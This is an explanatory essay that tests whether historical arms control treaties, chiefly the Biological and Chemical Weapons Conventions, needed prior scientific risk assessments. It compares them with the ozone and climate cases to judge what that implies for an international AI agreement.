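# Arms control treaties concluded without prior scientific risk assessments, and what they imply for AI

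## Two routes to a treaty, and the argument about AI

An arms control treaty is an agreement between states that limits how many weapons they may hold or where they may put them, or bans the weapons altogether. Governments have made such agreements for two centuries, but the best known date from the Cold War and the years just after it. They include the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which ban whole classes of weapon, and a series of nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. All of these are legally binding, unlike a joint declaration or a political pledge.

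In the usual account of environmental treaties, scientists from many countries first agree that a danger is real, and governments then negotiate rules to deal with it. Weapons treaties are usually thought to owe little to agreed science and a great deal to power, fear and timing. The contrast matters for artificial intelligence because governments have begun to discuss international limits on it while experts still disagree about how dangerous it is. Waiting for experts to agree could delay a treaty for a long time, but if governments concluded weapons treaties without such agreement, perhaps they don't need it for an AI treaty either.

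### Science first

In the assessment-then-treaty model, an international panel of experts first produces a consensus risk assessment. This is a report on how likely and how severe a harm is, written under an international mandate and agreed on by experts from several countries. Governments then sign a framework convention that names the problem and commits them to keep meeting, but demands little else. Protocols with actual limits come later, and governments tighten them as the evidence gets stronger. *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy, calls the convention an "empty shell" for the protocols to fill. The model appeals to hesitant governments because they can sign the convention before they know what the limits will require of them.

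Some writers treat the scientific stage as indispensable. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, call shared scientific understanding a "necessary precondition" for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though no guarantee of it. Rowlands, in a London School of Economics thesis on ozone and climate, came to much the same view but added two more preconditions, tolerable costs at home and fairness between countries, and held that none of the three was enough alone. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Information as Influence*, argue that an assessment changes behaviour only if its audience finds it salient, credible and legitimate, which roughly means relevant to a decision they face, technically sound and fairly produced. That is a good reason to put rival countries' scientists on the same panel, because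 a report by one side's experts can fail to persuade the other side even when it is right.

Ozone is the textbook case of a treaty that followed scientific assessment. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up intact, break apart in strong sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. International assessments followed, one in 1981 and a much larger one in the middle of the decade. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Vienna Convention Final Act* (1985). The convention contained no controls, but the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 called for halving CFC production, and later amendments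 turned the cut into a phase-out. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that international scientific consensus had been "essential" and that a political deal had first required a common body of data.

The dates fit the model less neatly than that. UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40* presents the convention as the first time nations agreed to tackle a global environmental problem before anyone had proved it scientifically. About 150 scientists produced the large assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which ran to nearly 1,100 pages. The official chronology in the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1994), by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP, lists *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* in the same row as the Vienna Convention, but Benedick dates its publication to 1986, the year after governments signed the convention.

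A NASA history (2023) gives a more detailed sequence. In May 1985, two months after Vienna, a British team published its discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, which no existing model had predicted. An assessment that NASA issued in January 1986 contained little about the hole and projected a global ozone loss of 5 to 8 per cent by the end of the twenty-first century. Talks resumed in December 1986. By then the Reagan administration was divided over whether to wait for more science. The president's science adviser wanted no regulation until researchers had resolved more of the uncertainty, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency wanted a 95 per cent ban, and the 50 per cent cut was the compromise. Negotiators reached agreement in Montreal with only preliminary results from an expedition still investigating the cause of the hole. Strong evidence against CFCs came in October 1987, a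 month after the signing. In March 1988 the international Ozone Trends Panel reported losses over the populated northern latitudes.

Benedick called scientific consensus essential, but he also called the science at the time of the talks "speculative", resting on models that gave different and sometimes contradictory answers each time scientists refined them. Both statements can be true if scientists in 1987 agreed on a mechanism and a plausible danger but did not yet agree that the damage had begun.

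The sociologist Reiner Grundmann goes further in *Ozone and climate governance* (2018), rejecting the idea that science drove the policy and pointing to commerce. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1977, and its producers wanted foreign competitors under the same rules. Five firms in four countries dominated world production. Substitutes were also becoming available at low cost. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* bases its whole explanation on this last point. Commerce explains well who pushed for controls and who gave way. An American coalition of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before the formal talks opened. But commerce does not explain well why anybody wanted to get rid of CFCs in the first place. The spray-can ban came after Molina and Rowland's warning,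 and Rowland campaigned for it. The ozone case therefore strongly supports the view that a treaty needed a scientific warning, but gives much weaker support to the view that it needed an international panel to certify that warning.

The order of events is clearer in the climate case, but the result is worse. The United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, modelling it, according to NASA, on the Ozone Trends Panel. Representatives of 195 governments approve the summary of each report line by line, and a full cycle takes five to seven years. The first report came out in 1990, and the framework convention followed on 9 May 1992 (*How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*). The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 bound industrialised countries to cut emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels. The Paris Agreement of 2015 relied instead on voluntary national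 pledges, and the United States left it in January 2026. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) counts six IPCC reports in 37 years and links each closely to high-level climate policy. That is fair as an account of when diplomacy happened, but Grundmann points out that governments have controlled carbon dioxide far less than CFCs, even though scientists had studied it for far longer. Nearly all economic activity produces carbon dioxide, and agreeing on a report does not change that.

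### Interests first

In the rival account, treaties begin with strategic calculation, a government's judgement of what it would gain or lose from an agreement relative to its rivals. When the calculation on both sides favours a deal, or nearly does, a trigger event such as a crisis, an accident, a war or a new leader makes it politically possible. Scientists take part too, but mostly as advisers to their own governments, often in secret, and often on whether a weapon works. Diplomats did not need an international panel to tell them that a hydrogen bomb is dangerous. The hard questions were who would gain more and who might cheat, so negotiators focused on verification, which is how parties check that the others are complying.

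*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, explains the superpowers' arms reductions as pragmatic bargains built on reciprocity and strategic stability (a balance in which neither side gains by striking first). Two nuclear cases illustrate the point. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous atomic work under an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In 1968 both countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports one explanation for the difference. Moscow saw the 1946 plan as a way to lock in an American lead, and the later treaty became possible once each superpower was vulnerable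 to the other and both wanted to stop further spread. On this account, the change that mattered was in the balance of power, since the bomb's effects were already known in 1946.

Some statistical evidence also supports this. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. The 1990s produced 17 new agreements with independent verification and the 2000s produced none, which they attribute to a political opening at the end of the Cold War that later closed. The study came out of a two-day research sprint, and counts by decade cannot show why any government signed. But knowledge about nuclear weapons did not decline between 1995 and 2005, so the run of verified treaties did not end because scientific agreement about harm was lost.

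The two accounts can overlap, though people often argue as if they were opposites. An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks observes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. A report on harm cannot create one either, unless it changes a government's strategic calculation by convincing it that a technology will hurt its own people no matter who wins the race. The ozone assessments could do this because a thinner ozone layer would expose every country's population to more ultraviolet radiation. Whether any weapons study did so has to be judged case by case.

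### The argument to be tested

The weapons record, on the interests-first reading, leads to an argument about AI:

1. Governments concluded the main weapons treaties without a consensus risk assessment deciding the matter.
2. They could do this because of features that weapons have.
3. AI shares those features.
4. So a binding agreement on AI need not wait for agreed science, and growing scientific agreement is only a weak sign that such an agreement is near.

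The historical claim depends heavily on the word "deciding", because a UN expert report on chemical and biological weapons did appear in July 1969, before the biological treaty. Whether that report, or any like it, changed governments' positions still needs checking. A second weakness is harder to fix. A list of signed treaties omits negotiations that failed, so it would not show whether disputes over the evidence ended some of them early.

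The argument includes the claim about features because history alone proves nothing about a new technology. Weapons treaties may not have needed a prior scientific assessment because the harm was plain to everyone, or because only a handful of governments had to agree. If so, the record is a guide to AI only to the extent that the same conditions hold for AI.

People disagree most about whether the nuclear precedents apply to AI. The works in Hatz's review typically justify the comparison by citing the two technologies' strategic importance, their mix of civil and military uses, and the scale of the possible harm. They also list differences. AI is software, private companies lead its development, it changes fast, and there is no agreement about its risks like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. This last difference should worry anyone who argues that an AI treaty doesn't need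 a prior scientific risk assessment, because it suggests that nuclear negotiators did share an understanding of the harm, drawn from an event instead of a report, and that AI negotiators would have neither.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes limits on the most capable systems, avoids this difficulty by assuming that the signatories already regard the risk from AI as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s. It bases this assumption on a 2023 statement signed by leading AI figures from the United States and China, and on the argument that any state willing to negotiate would probably share the view. However, researchers who sign a statement do not commit their governments to it. The second reason is sound enough for designing a treaty, but it does not help predict whether states will negotiate one.

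Others would start with the environmental model. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), from the London foreign affairs institute Chatham House, argues that an international AI agency should take inspiration from the IPCC. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* proposes that NeurIPS, one of the field's main research conferences, run a similar process in which experts reach consensus through extended discussion rather than a vote. Of the publications that look to arms control, the FIIA paper argues that Cold War reciprocity could reduce danger in today's AI race. The War on the Rocks article, however, calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic", meaning that arms control offers ways of thinking about inspection and secrecy but no assurance that the parties' interests align.

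Pouget and colleagues, who favour assessment, consider the effects of AI harder to measure and predict than those of climate change. Companies hold much of the relevant data, and national strategic interests are more deeply involved. Both camps can use these points. They make an agreed report harder to write, and they also make AI look more like a security technology, one whose control depends mainly on its effect on the balance of power between states. Governments have supposedly managed without agreed reports for such technologies.

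The speed of AI development adds pressure. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) say in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. A panel on the IPCC's timetable would report on systems that were long out of use. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, and Pouget and colleagues recommended a separate yearly report on the most advanced systems for this reason. But even a yearly report takes time to change minds in governments.

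The conclusion about AI has two parts that need different evidence. To show that an agreement need not wait for an agreed scientific assessment, it is enough to find treaties that governments made without one, under conditions close enough to those of AI. Showing that scientific agreement is a weak sign of a coming treaty also requires looking at cases where scientists did agree. Climate is the best evidence, because the scientific case grew stronger over decades while binding targets gave way to pledges. A person could therefore agree with Rowlands that scientific consensus is necessary for a treaty and still consider it a poor predictor of one.

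### Four questions for each treaty

The historical claim can only stand or fall treaty by treaty. Four questions are enough to sort the cases:

1. Was there a report on harm?
2. Was it international and agreed?
3. Did it precede the decision?
4. Would the outcome probably have differed without it?

The third question is about when a government decided to act, which may be years before its diplomats sign anything. A report published in between can look influential without having influenced anyone. The last question is the hardest, because nobody can rerun the negotiation. The useful evidence is whether a government changed its position after the report appeared, whether its internal papers relied on the findings, and whether it had some other sufficient reason to act. Praise for a report in a treaty's preamble or a minister's speech is weak evidence, since governments like to cite science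 for what they already intend to do.

Experts write several kinds of study around a weapons negotiation, and only one kind is about harm. Much confusion comes from counting them all as risk assessments.

| Kind of study | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Study of harm | How likely and how severe is the damage? | A projection of ozone loss by 2100 if CFC use continues |
| Study of military utility | What would the weapon add to what a state's forces can already do? | An army's trial of whether nerve gas slows an attack better than ordinary shells |
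| Intelligence estimate | What does a rival have, and what does it intend? | A CIA forecast of the number of Soviet missiles in five years' time |
| Verification study | Could the parties catch a cheat? | The 1958 Geneva conference of experts on detecting secret nuclear tests |

The Geneva conference shows why the sorting matters. Scientists from both Cold War blocs studied whether instruments could detect an explosion, and did not assess what fallout does to people. It would therefore be a mistake to count their agreed report as a consensus risk assessment, even though they finished it five years before the first treaty limiting nuclear tests. The opposite mistake is to overlook a study of military utility because it was secret and national. If a general staff tells its president that a weapon is nearly useless, that advice may settle the matter without any agreed finding about harm.

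The test gives mixed results even for ozone. An agreed international report on harm preceded the Montreal Protocol, but not the Vienna Convention or the American spray-can ban. Benedick and Grundmann disagree about whether Montreal would have failed without the report. Most likely, governments would still have concluded some treaty, though probably a later and weaker one. The results are clearer for climate. An agreed international report existed two years before governments signed the 1992 convention, and even Grundmann, who is critical of the science-first account, credits the IPCC with helping to put the problem on the political agenda.

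## The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins for use as weapons, and requires them to destroy any they already hold. It went much further than the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but leaves states free to make and store them. Some parties to the protocol had also reserved a right to retaliate in kind, so they had promised only not to use such weapons first.

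Experts from both Cold War blocs agreed on a report about the effects of biological weapons almost three years before governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention. This complicates the claim that weapons treaties came about without a prior scientific assessment. But Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons before anyone asked for the report, and the American government had begun its own review before the experts finished writing.

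| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August 1968 | Britain proposes dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones |
| 20 December 1968 | The UN General Assembly asks for an expert report on both |
| 28 May 1969 | The Nixon administration orders a review of American policy |
| 1 July 1969 | The UN report comes out |
| 10 July 1969 | Britain tables a draft treaty |
| 25 November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons |
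| 14 February 1970 | Nixon extends the renunciation to toxins |
| March 1971 | The Soviet Union tables a draft on biological weapons alone |
| 5 August 1971 | The United States and the Soviet Union table identical drafts |
| 10 April 1972 | The convention opens for signature |
| 26 March 1975 | The convention enters into force |

According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, disarmament talks after the Second World War dealt with chemical and biological weapons together and made no progress for years. The British working paper proposed separating them and dealing with biological weapons first. The document list in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* dates the paper, and a statement on it by the minister Frederick Mulley, to 6 August 1968. That was four months before the General Assembly asked for a report and nearly eleven months before it received one.

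Britain's draft treaty came nine days after the report, and the government presented the two as connected. Its statement to Parliament on 10 July, in Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*, described the draft as a step towards the complete elimination that the UN Secretary-General had just urged. Nine days is very little time to conceive a treaty, draft it and clear it with ministers. Britain's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, sat on the UN panel, so the government could have known the conclusions by the middle of June, but even that was ten months after the working paper. The idea therefore predated the report, which gave Britain a good occasion to table the draft.

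### What the UN and WHO experts found

UN Secretary-General U Thant appointed fourteen experts to write the report. Five came from NATO countries, four from the Warsaw Pact and five from other states, including Ethiopia and Japan. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who argued for giving up these weapons, wrote in Scientific American's *Chemical and Biological Weapons* (1970) that governments had nominated the members. U Thant wrote in his foreword to the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969) that they acted in their personal capacities. Judging by their job titles, though, half worked for defence ministries or military research institutes, and two ran chemical and biological defence work in Canada and France.

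The group met for about a month in total, in three sessions between January and June 1969, and its report was unanimous. An agreed international assessment can therefore be faster than the IPCC's.

In one of the report's worked examples, an aircraft sprays germs along a line 100 kilometres long, across a wind of 10 kilometres an hour. The experts assumed that a tenth of the organisms would survive the spraying, that the survivors would die off at 5 per cent a minute, and that about 100 organisms were enough to infect a person. On those assumptions, half the unprotected people in an area of about 5,000 square kilometres would inhale an infective dose. In a later chapter, the experts estimated that one aircraft could cover up to 100,000 square kilometres, but warned that the area of effective dosage might be much smaller.

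A nerve gas attack would have to be heavier. Fifteen or sixteen aircraft carrying 250 tons of the gas could contaminate a city of 7 to 10 million people covering 1,000 square kilometres. If most of them were outdoors and unprotected, as many as half might die. The experts estimated that shelters, warning systems and medical aid for a developed country of 100 to 200 million people would cost more than $15 billion to $25 billion and would not guarantee full protection.

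The World Health Organization (WHO) supplied material to the UN group and published its own report in 1970. *Public health response to biological and chemical weapons* (2004) is the second edition of that report. WHO's consultants, among them the American biologist Joshua Lederberg, considered a much smaller attack than the UN group did. In Meselson's summary, one light bomber releasing 50 kilograms of dried anthrax spores would cause high mortality over at least 20 square kilometres, and the estimate was deliberately conservative. The UN scenario, as he describes it, used 10,000 kilograms, 200 times as much, so the two sets of figures do not conflict. The WHO report came out too late to affect Nixon's main decision. If WHO's work reached him earlier, it probably came through the UN report.

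None of these numbers came from wartime experience. The UN experts found no clear evidence that anyone had ever used germs as modern military weapons, and they extrapolated from laboratory work, field experiments and natural epidemics. Some governments knew more than they published. CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology* quotes a May 1947 message in which General Douglas MacArthur told Washington that Japanese scientists had confirmed experiments on humans. The US government agreed to keep the scientists' disclosures in intelligence channels and not to use them as evidence of war crimes.

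The UN report is mainly about severity. It contains no estimate of how likely an attack was, though the experts warned that a first use would carry a serious risk of escalation and that any country, including a poor one, could acquire a limited capability. They also briefly assessed military usefulness, observing that no country could entrust its security to these weapons alone, that nobody could predict their effects with assurance, and that abolishing them everywhere would not make any nation less secure. Because the report covered both harm and military usefulness, it is harder to tell which part influenced anyone.

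### The American review

Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, prompted the American review. On 30 April 1969 he asked Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, to have the government study its chemical and biological programmes immediately, because he expected criticism of them to grow. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) includes the declassified memorandum.

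Laird had good reason to expect criticism, although most of the trouble came from chemical weapons. Nerve gas had escaped from a test in Utah and killed thousands of sheep, some of them 40 miles away. The army planned to send 12,000 tons of outdated nerve-gas bombs across the country by land and dump them in the Atlantic. During the review, gas leaked from munitions on Okinawa. The accidents in Utah and Okinawa are clear examples of trigger events. The Senate voted 91 to 0 to require a public health review before the military transported lethal chemical agents or any biological agents within the country or tested them in the open air.

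Kissinger issued the study order, National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59), on 28 May, a month before the UN report was published. He directed the State and Defense departments, the CIA, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the president's science adviser to examine the threat from other countries, the usefulness of the weapons, the plans for using, testing and storing them, and whether the United States should ratify the Geneva Protocol.

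The President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists who gave the White House technical advice, had a panel working on the same subject. Led by Ivan Bennett, the director of New York University's medical centre, the panel found that biological weapons had little military value. The committee's study, finished that summer, recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological weapons, stop buying material for them and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, the science adviser, endorsed these recommendations in a memorandum to Kissinger on 22 October. He wanted the decision widely publicised because he thought earlier inconsistency had left the public cynical about official policy.

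The Pentagon's contribution ran so late that Kissinger extended the deadline to 5 October. Laird took an unusually close interest, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a State Department guide to the documents. He told his staff to consult him as they drafted papers on the main policy questions, and added by hand that he had requested the study himself. By late October his office wanted to keep only defensive research, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, disagreed.

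The clearest record of the reasoning is a ten-page summary that the staff of the National Security Council (NSC) wrote for a meeting on 30 October. They set out four choices on biological weapons:

1. Keep a full capability, including lethal agents.
2. Keep only incapacitating agents, which make people ill but seldom kill.
3. Keep no weapons but do research for both attack and defence.
4. Do research for defence only.

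According to the typed text, Laird's office recommended the fourth choice and all other agencies agreed. Somebody then wrote in "except JCS", meaning the Joint Chiefs, who may have supported one of the other choices.

The staff concluded that lethal biological agents had "no clearly defined military utility". They were unreliable, hard to control and probably redundant in an all-out nuclear war. They were also too slow for retaliation, since it would take time to detect an attack, deliver a counterattack and wait for the enemy to fall ill. Incapacitating agents might help in a first strike on an unprepared "third world" opponent who could not escalate, but otherwise offered no significant advantage. Cost was not an objection, as the summary lists the weapons as relatively cheap. The staff admitted that intelligence about other countries' programmes was very limited, but knew of no nation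 that regarded biological weapons as important to its security.

The summary also shows that the government was deciding whether it wanted the weapons before deciding whether to support the British draft treaty. Only defensive research was compatible with the draft, so the United States could consider supporting it only after making the fourth choice. Even then, the staff treated support as a separate decision that would depend on verification, other countries' reactions and other arms control talks.

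At the 30 October meeting, officials sent the full options paper back for changes. According to minutes from the Nixon Library (2019), they asked for a clearer line between offensive and defensive research and a section on the British draft. The revised report, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), dated 10 November, lists the UN Secretary-General's report among recent sources of controversy, alongside the accidents, the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and proposed restrictions in Congress. That passage treats the UN report as political pressure and does not cite its findings about the weapons.

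The full National Security Council met on 18 November. The day before, State Department officials had advised Secretary of State William Rogers to support Laird's position on biological weapons. According to the Office of the Historian's summary of the minutes, the discussion was mostly about chemical weapons, including the status of tear gas and herbicides under the Geneva Protocol. The biological question seems to have been nearly settled before the meeting.

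Nixon announced on 25 November that the United States would never use biological weapons, lethal or incapacitating, even in retaliation. It would destroy its stocks and confine itself to defensive research, and it supported the aims of the British draft. He promised only not to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons first, and he kept the right to make and store them. The first item in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) abolished the term "chemical and biological warfare" and required officials to refer to the two programmes separately. Laird had been pressing for this since the summer.

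### Nixon's reasons

Wampler points out that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision to renounce biological weapons in his memoirs, so historians have to look for the motives in government files. In a 2009 case study for the US National Defense University, Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan write that the motives included discouraging other states from building a "poor man's atomic bomb" and protecting the American chemical arsenal.

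A country with thousands of nuclear warheads gains almost nothing from being able to spread anthrax, whereas a country with none might gain a great deal. American factories and field trials drew those countries' attention to biological weapons and helped develop the technology they would need. Meselson made the same case in 1970, arguing that possessing the weapons added little or nothing to American deterrence, while their spread would be a major threat to the United States.

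Laird's office wanted to keep nerve gas to deter a Soviet chemical attack in Europe, but public anger about sheep deaths and leaking bombs was directed at both the chemical and biological programmes. Giving up the less valued biological weapons might relieve some of the pressure on the chemical programme. Laird's campaign against using a single term for both kinds of weapon fits this motive well. In December he sent Rogers and others a memorandum arguing that the two should be kept separate, citing their different value as deterrents and the "potential humanitarian dividends" of naming them separately.

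Nixon also enjoyed the politics of it. The next day he had Kissinger brief the White House staff on this and other achievements, to argue that Lyndon Johnson could not have managed them. He thought it would give "our house liberals something to think about".

Tucker notes in *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's history of the American programme, that Nixon cancelled the programme just when it had succeeded after 25 years of effort. The official explanation that the weapons were unpredictable looks less convincing if tests had shown that they worked. The argument from redundancy still holds, because if the United States could already destroy an enemy's cities with nuclear missiles, a reliable germ weapon would add little more than an unreliable one. The American papers' judgement of "low military utility" therefore applies to a nuclear superpower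 and would not hold for every government.

### From renunciation to treaty

The announcement left unclear whether it covered toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Since toxins do not multiply in the body, an official could class them as either chemical or biological. The American stock included 23,000 cartridges of lethal botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a toxin that causes severe food poisoning. The Joint Chiefs considered only the second worth further research. On 14 February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins too, including any that chemists might learn to make without bacteria. Sweden proposed in April that the British draft should cover toxins, the United States submitted an amendment in June, and Britain agreed in July, as NZPA-Reuter's *Germ Warfare Britain Accepts U.S. Amendment* reported at the time.

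The Soviet Union had meanwhile held out for a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons. In March 1971 it gave way and submitted a draft on biological weapons alone. The final text came directly from that draft, the minister Joseph Godber told Parliament (Hansard, 1971), although it covered much the same ground as the British one. Far less is public about Soviet reasons than about American ones. The UN report had been out for twenty months, so it does not explain the timing. The concession may have seemed small to Moscow because the United States, its main rival, had already renounced the weapons that the treaty would ban.

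On 5 August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts that differed only in title, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*. The British were unhappy because their own draft had banned use as well as possession. Their ambassador, Henry Hainworth, argued that states with reservations to the Geneva Protocol would keep a legal right to retaliate with biological weapons, and that this might make others suspicious of their research. The American Joint Chiefs also regretted the loss of the article on use. Neither objection changed the outcome, and twelve countries, including Britain, submitted the final text on 28 September. Governments signed it the following April in London, Moscow and Washington.

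### Did the science decide it?

Governments had a scientific assessment of the harm from biological weapons before they concluded the Biological Weapons Convention. The report was international and unanimous, and it falls short of a full consensus risk assessment only because it contains little about how likely the harm was. Britain chose its policy before the report, while the United States and the Soviet Union chose theirs afterwards, though the United States had ordered its review before the report came out. It is unclear whether governments would have concluded the convention without the report.

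There is a serious case that policymakers needed the scientists. Bennett was the American member of the UN group and chaired the panel that advised the White House. In June 1969 he was in New York agreeing on a text with a chemist from Moscow State University and others, and that summer US government advisers recommended renunciation. Meselson gave Kissinger, his former Harvard colleague, studies of the high risk and limited usefulness of biological weapons. Through scientists like these, the findings of the UN report could have reached the White House without anyone citing it.

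The UN report also helped to create a deadline. The General Assembly was due to discuss chemical and biological weapons that autumn, and Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the UN, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the policy was not settled. Kissinger promised him guidance soon after the November meeting. A report can force officials to decide by a certain date even if it doesn't change what they believe about a weapon.

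The scientific advice that influenced the US decision to give up biological weapons was national and concerned their military usefulness. Bennett's panel told the White House that the weapons had little military value, much of Meselson's advice to Kissinger concerned their limited utility, and the NSC staff based their case for giving them up on the same point. The staff did consider the political damage from keeping the weapons, which the UN report probably increased, but weighed this against a military benefit they thought was close to zero.

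The history of chemical weapons supports this reply. The same fourteen experts, in the same report, hoped for the elimination of both chemical and biological weapons. Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones, and a treaty against chemical weapons took more than twenty years longer. According to the American papers, lethal chemicals might be useful in Europe in a way that germs were not, because retaliating with them would force Soviet troops to wear masks and heavy protective clothing too. The comparison is imperfect, since the UN experts also thought that germs could in some circumstances do far more damage than gas. But the severity of the harm is a poor guide to which weapons the United States kept, because U Thant wrote in his foreword that nuclear weapons were several orders of magnitude more destructive than either, and Nixon's review did not lead him to give those up.

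Both kinds of advice relied on the unpredictability of germs, which scientists had to establish. The UN experts regarded it as a danger to everyone, including the country that used them, and the NSC staff regarded it as a military defect. Scientific advice most likely did influence Nixon, chiefly through his own government's advisers and chiefly on whether the weapons were worth having. He would probably have renounced them without the UN report, though perhaps somewhat later. The evidence is too thin to say with any confidence that the Soviet Union would also have changed its position without the report.

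### A ban without inspections

The convention has no inspectorate and no routine checks, partly for technical reasons. The UN experts noted that growing germs for war takes much the same skills and equipment as making vaccines, and U Thant warned that small laboratories could produce the weapons cheaply, quickly and secretly. The treaty's wording also makes verification harder. It bans agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, so an inspector who found a tank of anthrax would also have to establish what it was for.

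The Soviet Union was also generally hostile to foreign inspectors on its territory. The British draft would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate any complaint that a state had used biological weapons. The final treaty instead sends complaints to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto. The United States accepted this because it expected to lose little if others cheated. Its officials believed that they could not detect a secret attack in time and would gain nothing by answering it in kind, so their own arsenal would not have protected them against a violator.

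France refused to sign the convention. Its representative told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in November 1971 that it could be the first step towards "disarmament without control". He complained that it banned only weapons that states were unlikely to use, and that it left states to check compliance through their own means of observation, which many did not have. France banned the weapons at home by law in 1972 and joined the convention in 1984.

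French concerns about the convention proved justified. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1975 while secretly running a very large biological weapons programme, much of it behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American analysts doubted this because satellite photographs had shown a heavily guarded site with ventilation and animal pens typical of a weapons facility, but the convention gave them no way to inspect it. In February 1992, almost twenty years after the convention was signed, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the outbreak had come from an accident at a secret weapons plant.

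The Soviet programme shows that governments could disagree about whether biological weapons had little military use. The American argument that nuclear weapons made them redundant should have applied equally to the Soviet Union, which also had a vast nuclear arsenal. Soviet leaders evidently saw some value in biological weapons, or feared that the Americans did. Meselson had written in 1970 that there seemed to be no serious interest in them "in high military circles anywhere". NSC officials had made a similar assumption in 1969, based on intelligence they knew to be poor.

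Soviet fear of American cheating had some basis. In 1975 a Senate inquiry into the CIA found that the agency had kept a small stock of agents and toxins in defiance of Nixon's order, including 100 grams of anthrax and some smallpox virus. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet programme, as did an American defensive effort that left room for research on offensive uses. The American stock was tiny beside the Soviet one, but neither government could inspect the other, and each had some grounds for suspicion.

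The Soviet Union gained no obvious military advantage from its biological weapons programme, and the people the programme is known to have killed at Sverdlovsk were Soviet citizens. In that limited sense, Nixon's advisers were right that the United States could manage without the weapons, but they were wrong to expect a rival in much the same position to reach the same conclusion.

Members of the convention later tried to add verification. A special conference in September 1994 launched negotiations on a legally binding protocol, but they broke down in August 2001 (Mathews, 2022, *Efforts to Strengthen the BTWC with a Legally Binding Protocol*). The Bush administration had rejected the text a month earlier. It doubted that the measures would catch violators, and feared that they would expose companies' confidential information and interfere with American biodefence research. An attempt to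 restart the negotiations failed in 2011. Dando and Whitby (2025), who worked on the effort from outside government in the 1990s, hope that states will resume it but consider rapid progress unlikely.

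## The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they hold. Unlike the biological treaty, it established an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. According to ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, 130 states signed the convention within two days of its opening in Paris in January 1993. It entered into force in April 1997 with 87 parties.

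### One report, two outcomes

The UN report of July 1969 covered chemical and biological weapons and expressed hope that both would be eliminated. Governments opened a treaty on biological weapons for signature within three years, but took more than twenty-three to produce one on chemical weapons.

An agreed report on harm does not seem to be enough to bring about a treaty. The chemical weapons ban came after the biological one, even though the harm from gas was far better documented than the harm from germs. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute, puts gas casualties in the First World War at about 1.3 million, 100,000 of them fatal.

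Armies had more use for gas than for germs. Britain and the United States argued in Geneva that germs had so little military value that a country that cheated would gain almost nothing, so a biological treaty could do without strict inspection. A chemical treaty needed strict inspection, and the Soviet bloc would not admit foreign inspectors. Bernauer is somewhat sceptical of this explanation for the delay, because generals who thought gas useful were reluctant to give it up anyway, and Nixon had chosen to keep it. Under either explanation, the chemical treaty was delayed because gas was militarily useful.

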